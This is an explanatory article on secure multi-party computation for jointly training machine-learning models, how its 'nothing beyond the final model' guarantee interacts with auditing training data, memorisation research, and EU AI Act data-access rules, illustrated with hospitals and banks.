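# Secure multi-party training and the auditing of training data: whether parties can learn only the final model while auditors check what it was trained on

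## How several parties train one model without showing each other their data

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. Cryptographers worked out the first general protocols in the 1980s. The function can be as simple as an average salary or as complex as training a machine-learning model. With MPC, organisations can get a model trained on their combined records without handing those records to anyone.

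Regulators and safety researchers want a way to inspect the data behind AI developers' models, and this secrecy makes that harder. An inspector would normally ask for the dataset, but after an MPC run nobody has it in one place.

For example, three hospitals want to predict which patients will need long stays next year. Each has too few patients to train a good model alone, and privacy law keeps them from pooling their records, so they train one model together under secure multi-party computation (MPC). A year later, a regulator asks whether the hospitals had the right to use those records and whether one of them left out its oldest patients.

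Each hospital here is a *data owner*, a party that contributes training data. The *computing parties* are the machines or organisations that run the protocol on the hidden data. A *model owner* receives the finished model, and the *auditor* is the regulator or an assessor working for it. One organisation can hold several roles. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of encrypted collaborative training, similarly distinguishes input, computing and output parties, but has no auditor role.

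The hospitals can run the computation themselves or pass it to outside servers. *Pencil* (2024) describes the trade-off. Outside servers can take in data from many owners, but the owners must trust those servers not to collude. Owners who run the computation themselves don't need that trust, but each additional owner makes the run noticeably slower.

### Secret sharing

Most MPC training starts from secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares. Suppose a patient spent 12 days in hospital last year. The hospital works modulo 101, so it counts from 0 to 100 and then starts again at 0. It picks two shares at random, 40 and 60, and computes the third as 12 − 40 − 60 = −88, which is 13 modulo 101. Each computing party gets one share.

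Two parties who combine their shares, 40 and 60, still learn nothing about the secret. If the missing share is 13, the secret is 12, if it is 14, the secret is 13, and so on through all 101 possibilities, which are equally likely.

To add two secrets, each party adds the shares it already holds. Here the second secret is 7:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
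| Shares of 12 | 40 | 60 | 13 | 12 |
| Shares of 7 | 77 | 5 | 26 | 7 |
| Shares of the sum | 16 | 65 | 39 | 19 |

No party sent a message. Multiplying a secret by a public number is just as easy, since each party multiplies its own share.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product (40 + 60 + 13) × (77 + 5 + 26) expands into nine terms, and each party can compute only one of them alone. Party 1 has 40 and 77, but the term 40 × 5 needs a share that party 2 must not show it. The usual way round this is a *Beaver triple*: random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, which a dealer shares out before the run. Say *a* = 50 and *b* = 91, so that *c* = 4,550, or 5 modulo 101. The parties jointly reveal two differences, *d* = 12 − 50 = 63 and *e* = 7 − 91 = 17. These carry no information about 12 and 7, because nobody among them knows *a* or *b*. The product is then

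$$xy = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e = 5 + 77 + 42 + 61 = 185 \equiv 84 \pmod{101},$$

which is 12 × 7. Once *d* and *e* are public, every party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. The price is one round of messages, though thousands of independent multiplications can travel in the same round.

Comparisons cost far more. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, give a small example of the reason, with two servers that work modulo 256 and use the upper half of the range for negative numbers. One server holds the share 201. If the other holds 60, the secret is 5; if it holds 50, the secret is 251, which stands for −5. The first server sees the same number either way. To find the sign, the two must work out how the carries run through the addition, bit by bit, and a neural network needs such comparisons constantly.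 Pentyala and colleagues estimate the running time as

$$T \approx T_{\text{comp}} + R\,\tau + \frac{S}{BW},$$

where *R* is the number of message rounds, τ the network delay, *S* the data sent and *BW* the bandwidth. In ordinary training on one machine the last two terms vanish.

### One training step on shares

Suppose the hospitals' model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts days in hospital next year as *w* × days last year. The current weight is 2, and the patient spent 12 days in hospital last year and 30 the year after. The computing parties hold all three numbers only as shares. They use a much larger modulus than 101, usually 2⁶⁴, and store fractions as scaled integers.

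1. The parties multiply *w* by 12 and get shares of the prediction, 24. This takes a round of messages.
2. Each party subtracts its share of the true value, 30. They now hold shares of the error, −6, and have sent nothing.
3. They multiply the error by 12, in another round, and get shares of the gradient, −72, which gives the direction and size of the correction.
4. Each party multiplies its gradient share by a public learning rate of 0.001 and subtracts the result from its share of *w*. The new weight is 2.072.

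Nobody has seen the 24, the −6 or the −72. The parties move to the next record, perhaps from another hospital, and after the last one they send their shares of *w* to the model owner, who adds them to recover *w*. A real network has many layers, so the parties must carry the error back through each of them (backpropagation). The functions between layers also require comparisons, exponentials and division.

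In federated learning, the better-known alternative, each hospital trains the model on its own premises and sends in updates. Capano and colleagues found that training on encrypted data can be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training, and that federated learning is about 10 times faster than encrypted training. But federated learning reveals the intermediate updates, and an attacker who sees gradients can sometimes reconstruct training records from them.

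### Which parties may cheat, and how many

A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may also break the protocol. In the multiplication above, it could add 1 to its share of *d* before revealing that share, and the product would be wrong without anyone noticing. Protocols that protect against malicious parties add checks that detect this.

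The other assumption is about how many of the computing parties are corrupt. An *honest majority* means that fewer than half are, so at most one out of three. This permits a more efficient design in which each party holds two of the three shares. Each of the nine terms in the product can then be computed by at least one party, so the parties can multiply without a Beaver triple. However, any two parties who collude can read all the shared data.

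*CryptDough* (2026), a system for analytics on secret-shared data, ran one pipeline over a wide-area network in 18 minutes with protection against a malicious minority, and in just over an hour with protection against a malicious majority. The pipeline included running a model but not training one.

Most work on MPC training assumes semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but may try to learn about others' data from the messages they receive. That assumption is fair for three hospitals that mainly fear leaks. It is weaker when an auditor is involved, because a data owner with something to hide has a reason to deviate from the protocol. Stronger protocols protect against such deviation, but they don't show the auditor that the training data is real, because a hospital can enter invented patients and still follow the protocol.

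### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who arrives a year after training needs some assurance that the file a hospital produces is the one it used. A *commitment* provides part of that assurance. Before training, the hospital joins its file to a long random string, runs both through a cryptographic hash function and publishes the result, a value of perhaps 32 bytes. The value reveals nothing useful about the file, and the hospital cannot find a second file that matches it. To open the commitment, the hospital gives the auditor the file and the string, and the auditor recomputes the hash. Without the random string, anyone could test guesses about the file against the published value, and a commitment to a whole number between 0 and 100 would take at most 101 guesses to uncover. A commitment shows that the file has not changed, but not that its contents are true, so a hospital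 could still commit to records of invented patients. The auditor also needs a way to check that the shares used in training came from the committed file.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The textbook example uses a red ball and a green ball, identical except for colour, and a colour-blind verifier. The verifier hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who can see the colours always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, he would have to guess, and would get twenty rounds right less than once in a million attempts. The verifier becomes convinced that the colours differ but doesn't learn which ball is red. Modern proofs use algebra instead of balls, and usually replace the conversation with a single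 string that anyone can check. The statement can be "the file behind this commitment contains no patient under 18", or "this model is the result of running this procedure on that file", in which case the proof is a *proof of training*. *VeriLoRA* produces such proofs for fine-tuning language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### What MPC training can do in late 2026

MPC training already works for a model like the hospitals'. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), medical institutions send shares to three dedicated computing parties and can then go offline. Training a small network for 20 passes over the data took about 1,200 seconds on a fast local network, and about 2,700 seconds when the researchers cut the bandwidth to a fifth. A separate task was to estimate the share of leukaemia cells in a sample,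 and the mean error was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary baseline.

Language models are much harder to train this way, and most projects avoid updating every parameter because it takes so much time and traffic. For RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, a single iteration on long inputs took roughly 10 minutes and 970 GB of traffic. Ma, Makri and Zisaric (2026), in *PriFT*, use a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) only to extract features and train a small network on those. You, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *PriFFT*, freeze the body of the model and train its last layers on shares. With BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, they reached 84.2% accuracy on film-review sentiment, against 85.1% in plaintext (ordinary, unencrypted training). *SecP-Tuning* (2025) does without backpropagation. It adjusts a prompt by trial and error,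 and the data owner computes the losses in plaintext.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues present *VeilTune* (November 2026) as the first protocol to fine-tune a pretrained language model with backpropagation entirely inside MPC. It trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. If a layer computes *hW*, LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds a correction *hAB*, where *A* and *B* are very narrow matrices. The adapter has about 131,000 weights, in the last eight of RoBERTa-large's 24 blocks.

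The two parties, a data owner and a model owner, are semi-honest, and a trusted dealer supplies the random material. The original weights are public, so the data owner runs the first 16 blocks on its own machine and secret-shares only the results. The two parties then compute the remaining blocks, the gradients and the weight update on shares, and reveal only the final adapter, and only to the model owner. Earlier protocols showed the data owner intermediate results, and Xie and colleagues demonstrate that it could use them to copy the adapter.

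The table compares the protocol with its predecessors. Time and traffic are for the film-review task, SST-2, on a local network. The average covers four text-classification tasks.

| Method | Time | Traffic per party | Accuracy, SST-2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeilTune | 2.5 h | 3.9 TB | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| SecP-Tuning | 8.8 h | 14.2 TB | 88.1% | 76.9% |
| All parameters, in MPC | 65.9 h | 67.4 TB | 85.4% | 80.5% |
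| Same adapter, in plaintext | – | – | 86.7% | 83.2% |

The figures in the second and third rows come from the SecP-Tuning paper and were measured on different hardware, so the speed comparison is approximate. Only part of the gain in accuracy comes from backpropagation. In plaintext tests, tuning an adapter instead of a prompt accounted for 4.8 of the 6.3 points between the two approaches. VeilTune's totals leave out the dealer's preparatory work, which adds about a quarter to the traffic. The same run takes 27.7 hours over a wide-area network, which is the more likely setting for separate hospitals.

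Most of the remaining accuracy gap between VeilTune and plaintext training comes from rare errors when the parties trim surplus digits from their shares, which they must do after each multiplication. A failed trim throws a value off by billions, and each training step involves millions of trims, so some steps are ruined. VeilTune detects these steps by their extremely large gradients and cancels them with a secret bit. It cancels about a tenth of the steps on SST-2 and half on a task with longer texts. Without this, accuracy on the hardest task falls from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to chance. Neither party learns which steps were cancelled, so neither could tell an auditor from its own records which updates the model contains.

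This is far from the scale of pretraining a frontier model. The SST-2 run went over 32 training sentences 150 times. The sentences averaged 17 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the run processed about 82,000 tokens, at roughly nine per second. Large open models were already training on some 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At VeilTune's pace, that would take more than 50,000 years, even with a model perhaps a thousand times smaller than a frontier model and only a third of its blocks on shares. More machines would reduce the time, but each token would still require nearly 50 MB of traffic per party.

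No published MPC run from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a larger language model than this. Even running a trained model under MPC is slow. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security assurances for hosted models, the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way took about five minutes to generate each token.

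## What "nothing beyond the final model" promises, and to whom

People usually summarize MPC training by saying that the parties learn nothing beyond the final model. Cryptographers have defined this promise exactly, and whether an audit would break it depends on that definition.

### The imaginary trusted party

Suppose the three hospitals all trusted one person completely. They would give this person their files, *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃, and the person would train the model alone, give it to the model owner and tell nobody anything else. Cryptographers call this imaginary helper an *ideal functionality* and write its job as a function, *f*(*D*₁, …, *D*ₙ) = *M*. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in *How to Play Any Mental Game* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, parties can achieve the same result without the helper by exchanging messages, for any function that a computer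 can evaluate efficiently. If some parties are malicious, their result needs an honest majority.

To test whether a protocol does "as well as the trusted person", we compare each party's real view with a simulated one. A party's *view* consists of its input, its random choices and every message it receives during the run. A *simulator* is an efficient algorithm that gets only that party's input and output and tries to produce a fake view. If no efficient test can tell the fake view from the real one, the party learned nothing more from the messages, because it could have produced them itself from its input and output.

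The previous section's multiplication of 12 by 7 can serve as an example, with party 1 as the one who learns the product, 84. During the run, party 1 sees the other parties' shares of the two masked differences. These are uniformly random, so the simulator draws random numbers in their place. At the end, party 1 sees the others' shares of the product, and all three shares must add up to 84 modulo 101. If party 1's own share is 20, the simulator draws a second at random, say 90, and computes the third as 84 − 20 − 90 = −26, which is 75 modulo 101. The simulator has produced something that looks exactly like a real run without using either factor.

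For a group *C* of semi-honest parties who pool what they see, with inputs *D_C* and outputs *y_C*, the requirement is that some simulator *S_C* satisfies

$$\bigl(S_C(D_C,\,y_C),\; f(D_1,\dots,D_n)\bigr)\;\approx_c\;\bigl(\text{view}_C,\;\text{outputs of all parties}\bigr)$$

for every possible set of inputs. The sign ≈_c means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two sides apart except with negligible probability.

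The outputs appear on both sides because many functions involve chance. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) gives the example of two parties who should each receive their own random sample of the pooled records. If a faulty protocol sends both the same sample, each view looks correct on its own, but each party knows what the other received. The same flaw would ruin a spot check, in which an auditor draws records at random and the hospitals must not find out which.

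The requirement covers groups because a protocol can be safe against each party alone and still fail when two of them share what they have seen. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, describe such a protocol for adding numbers. Suppose four hospitals use it. Hospital 1 adds a secret random number to its figure and passes the result to hospital 2. Hospitals 2, 3 and 4 each add their own figure in turn and pass the total on, and hospital 1 then subtracts the random number and announces the answer. But if hospitals 2 and 4 collude, they can find hospital 3's figure by subtracting what 2 sent from what 4 received. The trusted person would have told them only the total, from which they could work out only the sum of hospital 1's and hospital 3's figures.

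For malicious parties, Canetti (2000), in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, compares attacks instead of views. A protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, some attacker could achieve the same effect against the trusted person, where it can only choose the corrupted parties' inputs and read their outputs. Canetti uses an example to show why checking secrecy and correctness separately isn't enough. Suppose two parties want to know whether their secret bits differ. Party A sends its bit to party B, and B announces the answer. No secrecy is lost, since either could work out the other's bit from the answer anyway, and the answer is correct for the bits they used. But B can pick its bit after seeing A's, and so choose the result. A hospital that could choose its records after seeing everyone else's would have similar power over the model.

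In practice, protocol designers often list the leaks they permit. Xie and colleagues let the model owner learn the length of each training text and the position of the blank that the model fills in, in addition to the adapter.

### What the output gives away

Suppose two hospitals use a protocol to add their secret numbers and get 42. The hospital that entered 12 then knows that the other entered 30. The protocol is still perfectly secure, because a trusted person who added the numbers for them would also have announced 42.

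A trained model is also an output. In the previous section, training on one patient moved the hospitals' single weight from 2 to 2.072. Anyone who knows the starting weight and the learning rate can calculate the gradient, −72. If the patient spent *x* days in hospital last year and *y* the year after, then *x*(2*x* − *y*) = −72, and only twelve pairs of whole numbers fit, including the true pair, (12, 30), and a false one, (3, 30). If the hospitals had trained on ten thousand patients, one weight could hardly identify any of them. A language model has millions or billions of weights and stores some of its training text word for word.

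Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how much text a model memorises during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a million short passages, going through them once. They then gave it the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly, excluding passages it could already complete before fine-tuning. The rate was 0.015% for web text and 4.6% for emails from the Enron company. Repeated and templated text accounts for much of the memorisation in emails. In a second family of models, the rate grew with model size as a power law with exponents from 0.39 to 0.83, depending on the data, so a model ten times larger would memorise about 2.5 to 7 times as much.

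This test favours the attacker, who already has the first half of each passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared it with ordinary use, on models whose entire training corpora are public. When the prompts were everyday sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 14 to 52 when the prompts were the openings of training documents. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did from those openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates.

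A determined attacker can extract more. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of two copyrighted books from one commercial model despite its safeguards, although most of their attempts yielded a tenth of a book or less.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that a model can also reproduce text it was not trained on, for instance by copying from the prompt, so a measurement needs a comparison with similar text from outside the training set. A test can also miss memorised text, which is in the model whether or not anyone extracts it, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). That paper cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences.

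The closest measurement for hospitals comes from *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested their model, which generates a patient's future record as a series of medical codes, on patients from its training data. They deleted any code that pointed directly to a sensitive diagnosis, then flagged a patient when more than 30% of the generated records contained one. They flagged nobody when the model was given only age and other demographics. When it was also given the first 50 codes of each record, they flagged 202 patients for mental illness. Of those flags, 72% were correct, but they identified only 11% of all patients with mental illness.

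Some of this is ordinary medical inference. A doctor might have suggested HIV, as the model did, for a patient with a very low count of one kind of immune cell. It's harder to explain why the model suggested alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when it was given little more than a history of falls.

None of this counts against an MPC protocol. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need only the finished adapter. A data owner who worries about these attacks can remove the passages most likely to be memorised before training. Borkar and colleagues can predict which passages those are from the public base model, and removing the riskiest ones barely reduced accuracy. Another protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result.

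### False inputs, open owners and a free choice of function

The trusted person trains on whatever data they receive, so a hospital can still submit records of invented patients, or records chosen to make the model misbehave. Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, suggests requiring signed inputs and checking the signatures inside the computation, which can add a lot of overhead. A signature shows who issued a record, but the auditor would still have to trust the issuer.

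MPC also doesn't stop a hospital from disclosing its own patients' data. The definition limits what a party can learn about other parties' inputs. Hospital 1 keeps *D*₁ on its own disks, and the cryptography doesn't prevent it from showing *D*₁ to a regulator or a newspaper. But disclosing its own data can reveal another hospital's. If the total of 42 is public and one hospital publishes its figure of 12, anyone can work out that the other's is 30.

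The biggest gap is that secure multi-party computation, as Lindell and Pinkas write, "does not ask the question of whether the functionality should be computed". Xie and colleagues' attack on earlier fine-tuning protocols shows why this matters. A data owner could use the intermediate results for 32 training examples to build a copy of the model owner's adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. The protocols' security proofs still held, because their designers had listed the intermediate results among the things the data owner was allowed to see.

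### Adding an auditor

Suppose the hospitals agree, before training, that an auditor will receive an answer *a* = *A*(*D*₁, …, *D*ₙ, *M*), where *A* is the *audit function*. It might count the patients under 18, or check that each hospital's records go back at least ten years. The trusted person still trains the model and gives *M* to the model owner, but now also gives *a* to the auditor.

This needs no new theory. *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction* (Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen, 2009) defines MPC from the start as a computation in which each party may get a different output. One of its examples is a blind signature, where a user obtains a signature on a message and the signer learns nothing. The proof by Goldreich and colleagues covers both the longer and the shorter job. If the hospitals receive no output, the guarantees are as follows.

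| Party | Puts in | Receives | A simulator must reproduce its view from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 | *D*₂ | nothing | *D*₂ |
| Outside computing party | nothing | nothing | public settings only |
| Model owner | nothing | *M* | *M* |
| Auditor | nothing | *a* | *a* |

Only the last row is new. Hospital 2 and the model owner learn no more about hospital 1's patients than they would without an audit.

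Suppose *A* returns every file in full. The protocol still satisfies the definition, because the auditor's simulator receives all the files as part of the auditor's output and can use them to run the whole protocol by itself and copy down the messages. Goldreich and colleagues noted in their original paper that the privacy requirement "holds vacuously" if the agreed function simply returns its inputs. The definition therefore ensures that nobody receives more than the parties agreed to in advance, but it sets no limit on how much they may agree to give an auditor.

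The popular version of the promise, "nothing beyond the model", isn't neutral. For the auditor, it holds only if the answer could have come from the model alone, which means that some efficient algorithm *S* satisfies

$$(D_1,\dots,D_n,\,M,\,S(M))\;\approx_c\;(D_1,\dots,D_n,\,M,\,a).$$

Any test of the model's behaviour meets this condition. If the auditor wants to know how often the model errs on a public set of test patients, *S* can run the model on that set. An auditor who doesn't hold the model learns something about it from the result, but nothing the model owner couldn't have told them.

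Facts about the data usually fail the condition, as the one-weight model shows. A patient with 12 days in hospital last year and 30 the year after produces the weight 2.072, and so does a patient with 3 and 30. Suppose the auditor asks whether the patient spent more than a week in hospital last year. The true answer is yes for the first patient and no for the second, but *S* receives 2.072 both times. If it answers yes with probability *p*, it is wrong about the first patient with probability 1 − *p* and about the second with probability *p*, so it is wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. The same argument applies whenever two datasets lead to the same model but differ on the auditor's question. It doesn't apply to a few facts, such as the presence of a passage that the model has memorised and will reproduce.

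Malicious security assures an auditor that *a* is the correct answer for the data that went into the run, whether real or invented, but it doesn't always ensure that the auditor receives *a*. When half or more of the parties may be corrupt, the standard definition lets the attacker see its own output before deciding whether the others get theirs. A model owner under the attacker's control could therefore collect the model and halt the run before the auditor receives anything. Protocols can rule this out when a majority of the parties are honest.

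### Access demanded after training

The situation changes if nobody mentioned an auditor until the run was over. Fuller (2018) observes in the lecture notes *CSE 5854* that the ideal functionality runs only once, since honest parties would notice if someone asked them to take part again. A regulator who arrives a year later finds that each hospital has its own file, the model owner has the model, and the computing parties may still have some old shares on their disks.

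One way for a regulator to learn about the training data is through its owners. Each can hand over its file, voluntarily or under a legal order, or all of them can join a new computation that answers the regulator's question. MPC prevents neither, but without a commitment made at training time, the regulator can't tell whether these files are the ones used to train the model.

The other way is through the computing parties. With the simple shares of the previous section, the regulator needs all three parties, and with the honest-majority design it needs any two. Technically this is an attack, because the theory doesn't distinguish between a server whose operator obeys a subpoena and one that a hacker has broken into. Cramer and colleagues explain that the standard model gives the attacker a corrupted party's entire history, partly because nobody else can check whether that party deleted its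 old data. If the operators did delete their shares, the regulator can't use this route.

If the protocol is secure, a regulator cannot recover the training records from the network traffic, or from a single server, without anyone's help. If a regulator could, a criminal with the same access could too, and the protocol would fail the simulation test.

The hospitals can, however, agree to a later audit without knowing what the auditor will ask. Canetti notes that some cryptographic tasks have several phases, each using the output of the one before. Cramer and colleagues describe a payment system of this kind, which stores everyone's balance and handles requests as they come in. A functionality for training could likewise store the hospitals' files and answer questions of an agreed type for, say, five years, perhaps only when two of the three hospitals approve. The computing parties would have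 to keep their shares for all five years, which gives an intruder that long to break into enough of the parties.

### An auditor who colludes with a data owner

Hospital 1 and the auditor may pool what they know. Cryptographers treat such a pair as a single attacker, and the simulator must reproduce their joint view from *D*₁ and *a*. Anything they can work out from these two inputs is therefore a permitted leak. If the auditor learns that the three files contain 310 patients over 80, and hospital 1 knows that 120 of them are its own, they can work out that the other two hospitals have 190 between them. If there were only two hospitals, they would learn the other's exact count.

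Hospital 1 can also choose its input with the audit in mind. Suppose the auditor asks whether any patient appears in more than one file, to check for double counting. Hospital 1 adds a record for a local politician who has never been its patient. If the files have no other patients in common, the pair learns from a "yes" that the politician was treated at one of the other hospitals. Even the semi-honest model allows this. Xie and colleagues note that a data owner who follows the protocol may still add sentences of its own choosing to its training data to learn from the results.

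The parties must therefore examine the audit function as if the auditor's answer might reach any data owner. They should also be careful about letting the auditor run one of the servers. An auditor who only receives an answer holds no shares, but one who runs a server in the honest-majority design needs only one colluding partner to read everything.

### The case that the two aims conflict

A critic can object that this neutrality is a trick of definition. The hospitals' patients, and perhaps their lawyers, understood that nobody would learn anything except the model. A guarantee that still holds when an auditor receives every record is weaker than the one they thought they had.

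The critic can add that real inspections are exploratory. An inspector notices something odd in a file and asks a question that nobody had planned. An audit function fixed before training can't do that, so it misses whatever its designers failed to foresee. The hospitals could agree to answer any question, but that would come close to handing over the data and would mostly defeat the promise to reveal nothing beyond the final model.

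A further argument comes from Lindell and Pinkas, who advocate MPC but reject a proposal that a census bureau run secure protocols with individual researchers instead of publishing tables. They reject it partly because a public body must act transparently, and people trust census results because others can compare them with separate studies. Private computations would remove that check. MPC training has a similar effect because it leaves shares and a model instead of the dataset and logs that an investigator can search after ordinary training on pooled data.

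The reply to the first objection is that confidentiality has usually allowed someone else to look. A bank's auditors see its customers' accounts, and customers don't usually regard this as a breach, because they know about the arrangement in advance and the auditors must keep what they see secret. Hospitals that write an auditor into the functionality, and tell their patients, make the same kind of arrangement, and they can show the auditor much less. An auditor who wants to know how many children are in the combined data can use MPC to receive only that number, instead of having to see records or trust the hospitals' own counts.

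Making the audit function public while keeping the data private partly answers the transparency argument. Anyone can then see what the auditor asked and object that it was the wrong question, but outsiders still can't check the answer against the records.

The point about exploratory inspection is the hardest to answer. An auditor who needs facts that don't follow from the model must receive more than "nothing beyond the model" allows, and better cryptography won't change that. A functionality that answers questions over several years softens the problem, because inspectors can follow up on what they find. But each answer reveals a little more, and an inspector who needs to read the records must be shown at least some of them. How serious the conflict is in practice depends on how often auditors need the records rather than a count or a yes-or-no answer.

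## What regulators may demand to see

Some laws entitle an auditor to read training records, and others only to learn facts about them. The three hospitals' forecast of hospital stays may fall outside the strictest rules, so credit scoring is a clearer test case. Suppose three banks use MPC to train a credit-scoring model on their combined loan records. Bank 1 receives the model, puts it into service under its own name and lets the other two banks use it. Bank 1 has its own records and the finished weights, but has never seen a record from bank 2 or bank 3.

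### "Full access" under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act is strictest about systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and sensitive uses such as credit scoring, hiring and border control (Annex III). National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on the EU market, enforce most of the rules.

Under Article 74, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must give these authorities "full access" to its documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. (Developers use validation data to tune a model and testing data to measure its performance.) The authorities may use this power only where relevant and only as far as their tasks require. They may get access through a programming interface or other remote tools, "where appropriate and subject to security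 safeguards".

Source code is harder to obtain than the data. The authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also first have exhausted the checks it can make with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor, provided the AI system is directly connected with financial services. *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025), a legal commentary on Article 74, describes two readings of this condition. The broad reading covers any AI system a bank uses and the narrow one would exclude systems such as the heating controls in its buildings, but both cover a credit-scoring model.

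The supervisor must keep what it sees confidential, including trade secrets. Article 78, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, obliges authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. Lawyers disagree about how this works in practice. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, which can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality, while regulators have to meet a high and undefined threshold. Margoni and King (2026) describe trade secrecy under the Act as a conditional entitlement that others can review, and they point to recent laws and court decisions that subject such claims to independent checks. If they are right, bank 1 can't refuse access just by calling its loan records a trade secret.

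### What the data must be like, and from when

The supervisor would look at the data mainly to check compliance with Article 10, on data governance. A provider's data management must cover, among other things, where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how the data was labelled and cleaned, and whether it contains biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

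Under the article, a combination of datasets may meet these standards even if no single dataset does, which suits joint training well. For example, bank 1 may have few young borrowers and bank 2 many, and together they may represent the market. But bank 1 must be able to show this, and it can't see the combined data.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The original date for most of them was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 74, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under Article 113. Supervisors can therefore already demand training data, but they can't yet enforce the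 standards they would check it against.

If bank 1 puts its model into service before December 2027 and never changes the design significantly, the Act won't apply to it as a high-risk system. Read literally, this exemption covers both the right of access and the data standards, so only the Act's outright prohibitions would still bind the bank. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

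The Omnibus also rewrote the rules on using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. A new Article 4a extends permission to do this from providers of high-risk systems to other providers and to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. No other party may receive or access the sensitive data, and whoever holds it must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

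Bank 2 therefore can't send its customers' ethnicity to bank 1 to check whether the banks' model disadvantages an ethnic group. It could enter the data into a joint computation, but the new article doesn't settle whether sending secret shares counts as transmitting the data. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) has been cautious about a similar question. Its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* warns against assuming that the updates exchanged in federated learning, or the resulting models, are anonymous. Because of the deletion rule, a supervisor who arrives late may also find that the data behind a bias check is gone.

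### A duty on one bank, data at three

The Act centres on the *provider*, which Article 3(3) defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Bank 1 fits this definition, so it must meet the data standards for all three banks' records and give the supervisor full access to them, even though it can open only its own records.

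Legal writers have noticed a similar mismatch in federated learning. *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024) notes that the Act makes the service provider responsible for developing and deploying a model. Burgler (2025), in *Federated Learning*, argues that the duties on data governance, bias and robustness are hard to meet in federated learning because lawmakers had centralised training in mind. MPC makes the problem worse because bank 1 receives nothing before the final model, whereas a federated-learning server at least receives updates from each participant.

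The supervisor can approach the other banks directly. Article 74 preserves the supervisor's general powers under EU product law, which cover deployers as well as providers. Banks 2 and 3 use the model, so they are deployers. If bank 3 had only contributed records, it would be neither a deployer nor a provider, and the supervisor would have to rely on banking law. That might work well for three banks in one country, which probably share a supervisor that can already examine their loan books. It would work less well for banks in three countries, or for data owners that no financial supervisor oversees, such as a telephone company that contributes payment histories.

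Bank 1 can also secure access by contract. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with suppliers of tools, services, components or processes on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The article doesn't mention datasets, so it's unclear whether it covers a bank that only supplies data, but a careful provider would want a written agreement anyway. The agreement could oblige banks 2 and 3 to keep their files, open them to a supervisor on request and take part in later joint computations.

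Making all three banks providers wouldn't help much. If each put the model into service under its own name, each would answer to the supervisor for the whole dataset while holding only part of it.

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that, while the Act was still a bill, critics warned that a right of access might be unworkable because the datasets might no longer exist. The critics also warned that forcing companies to keep the datasets could conflict with data protection law, which requires companies to hold as little personal data as possible. Lawmakers kept the right of access anyway. In the banks' case, the combined dataset has never existed in readable form, and each bank may have its own reasons to delete its part.

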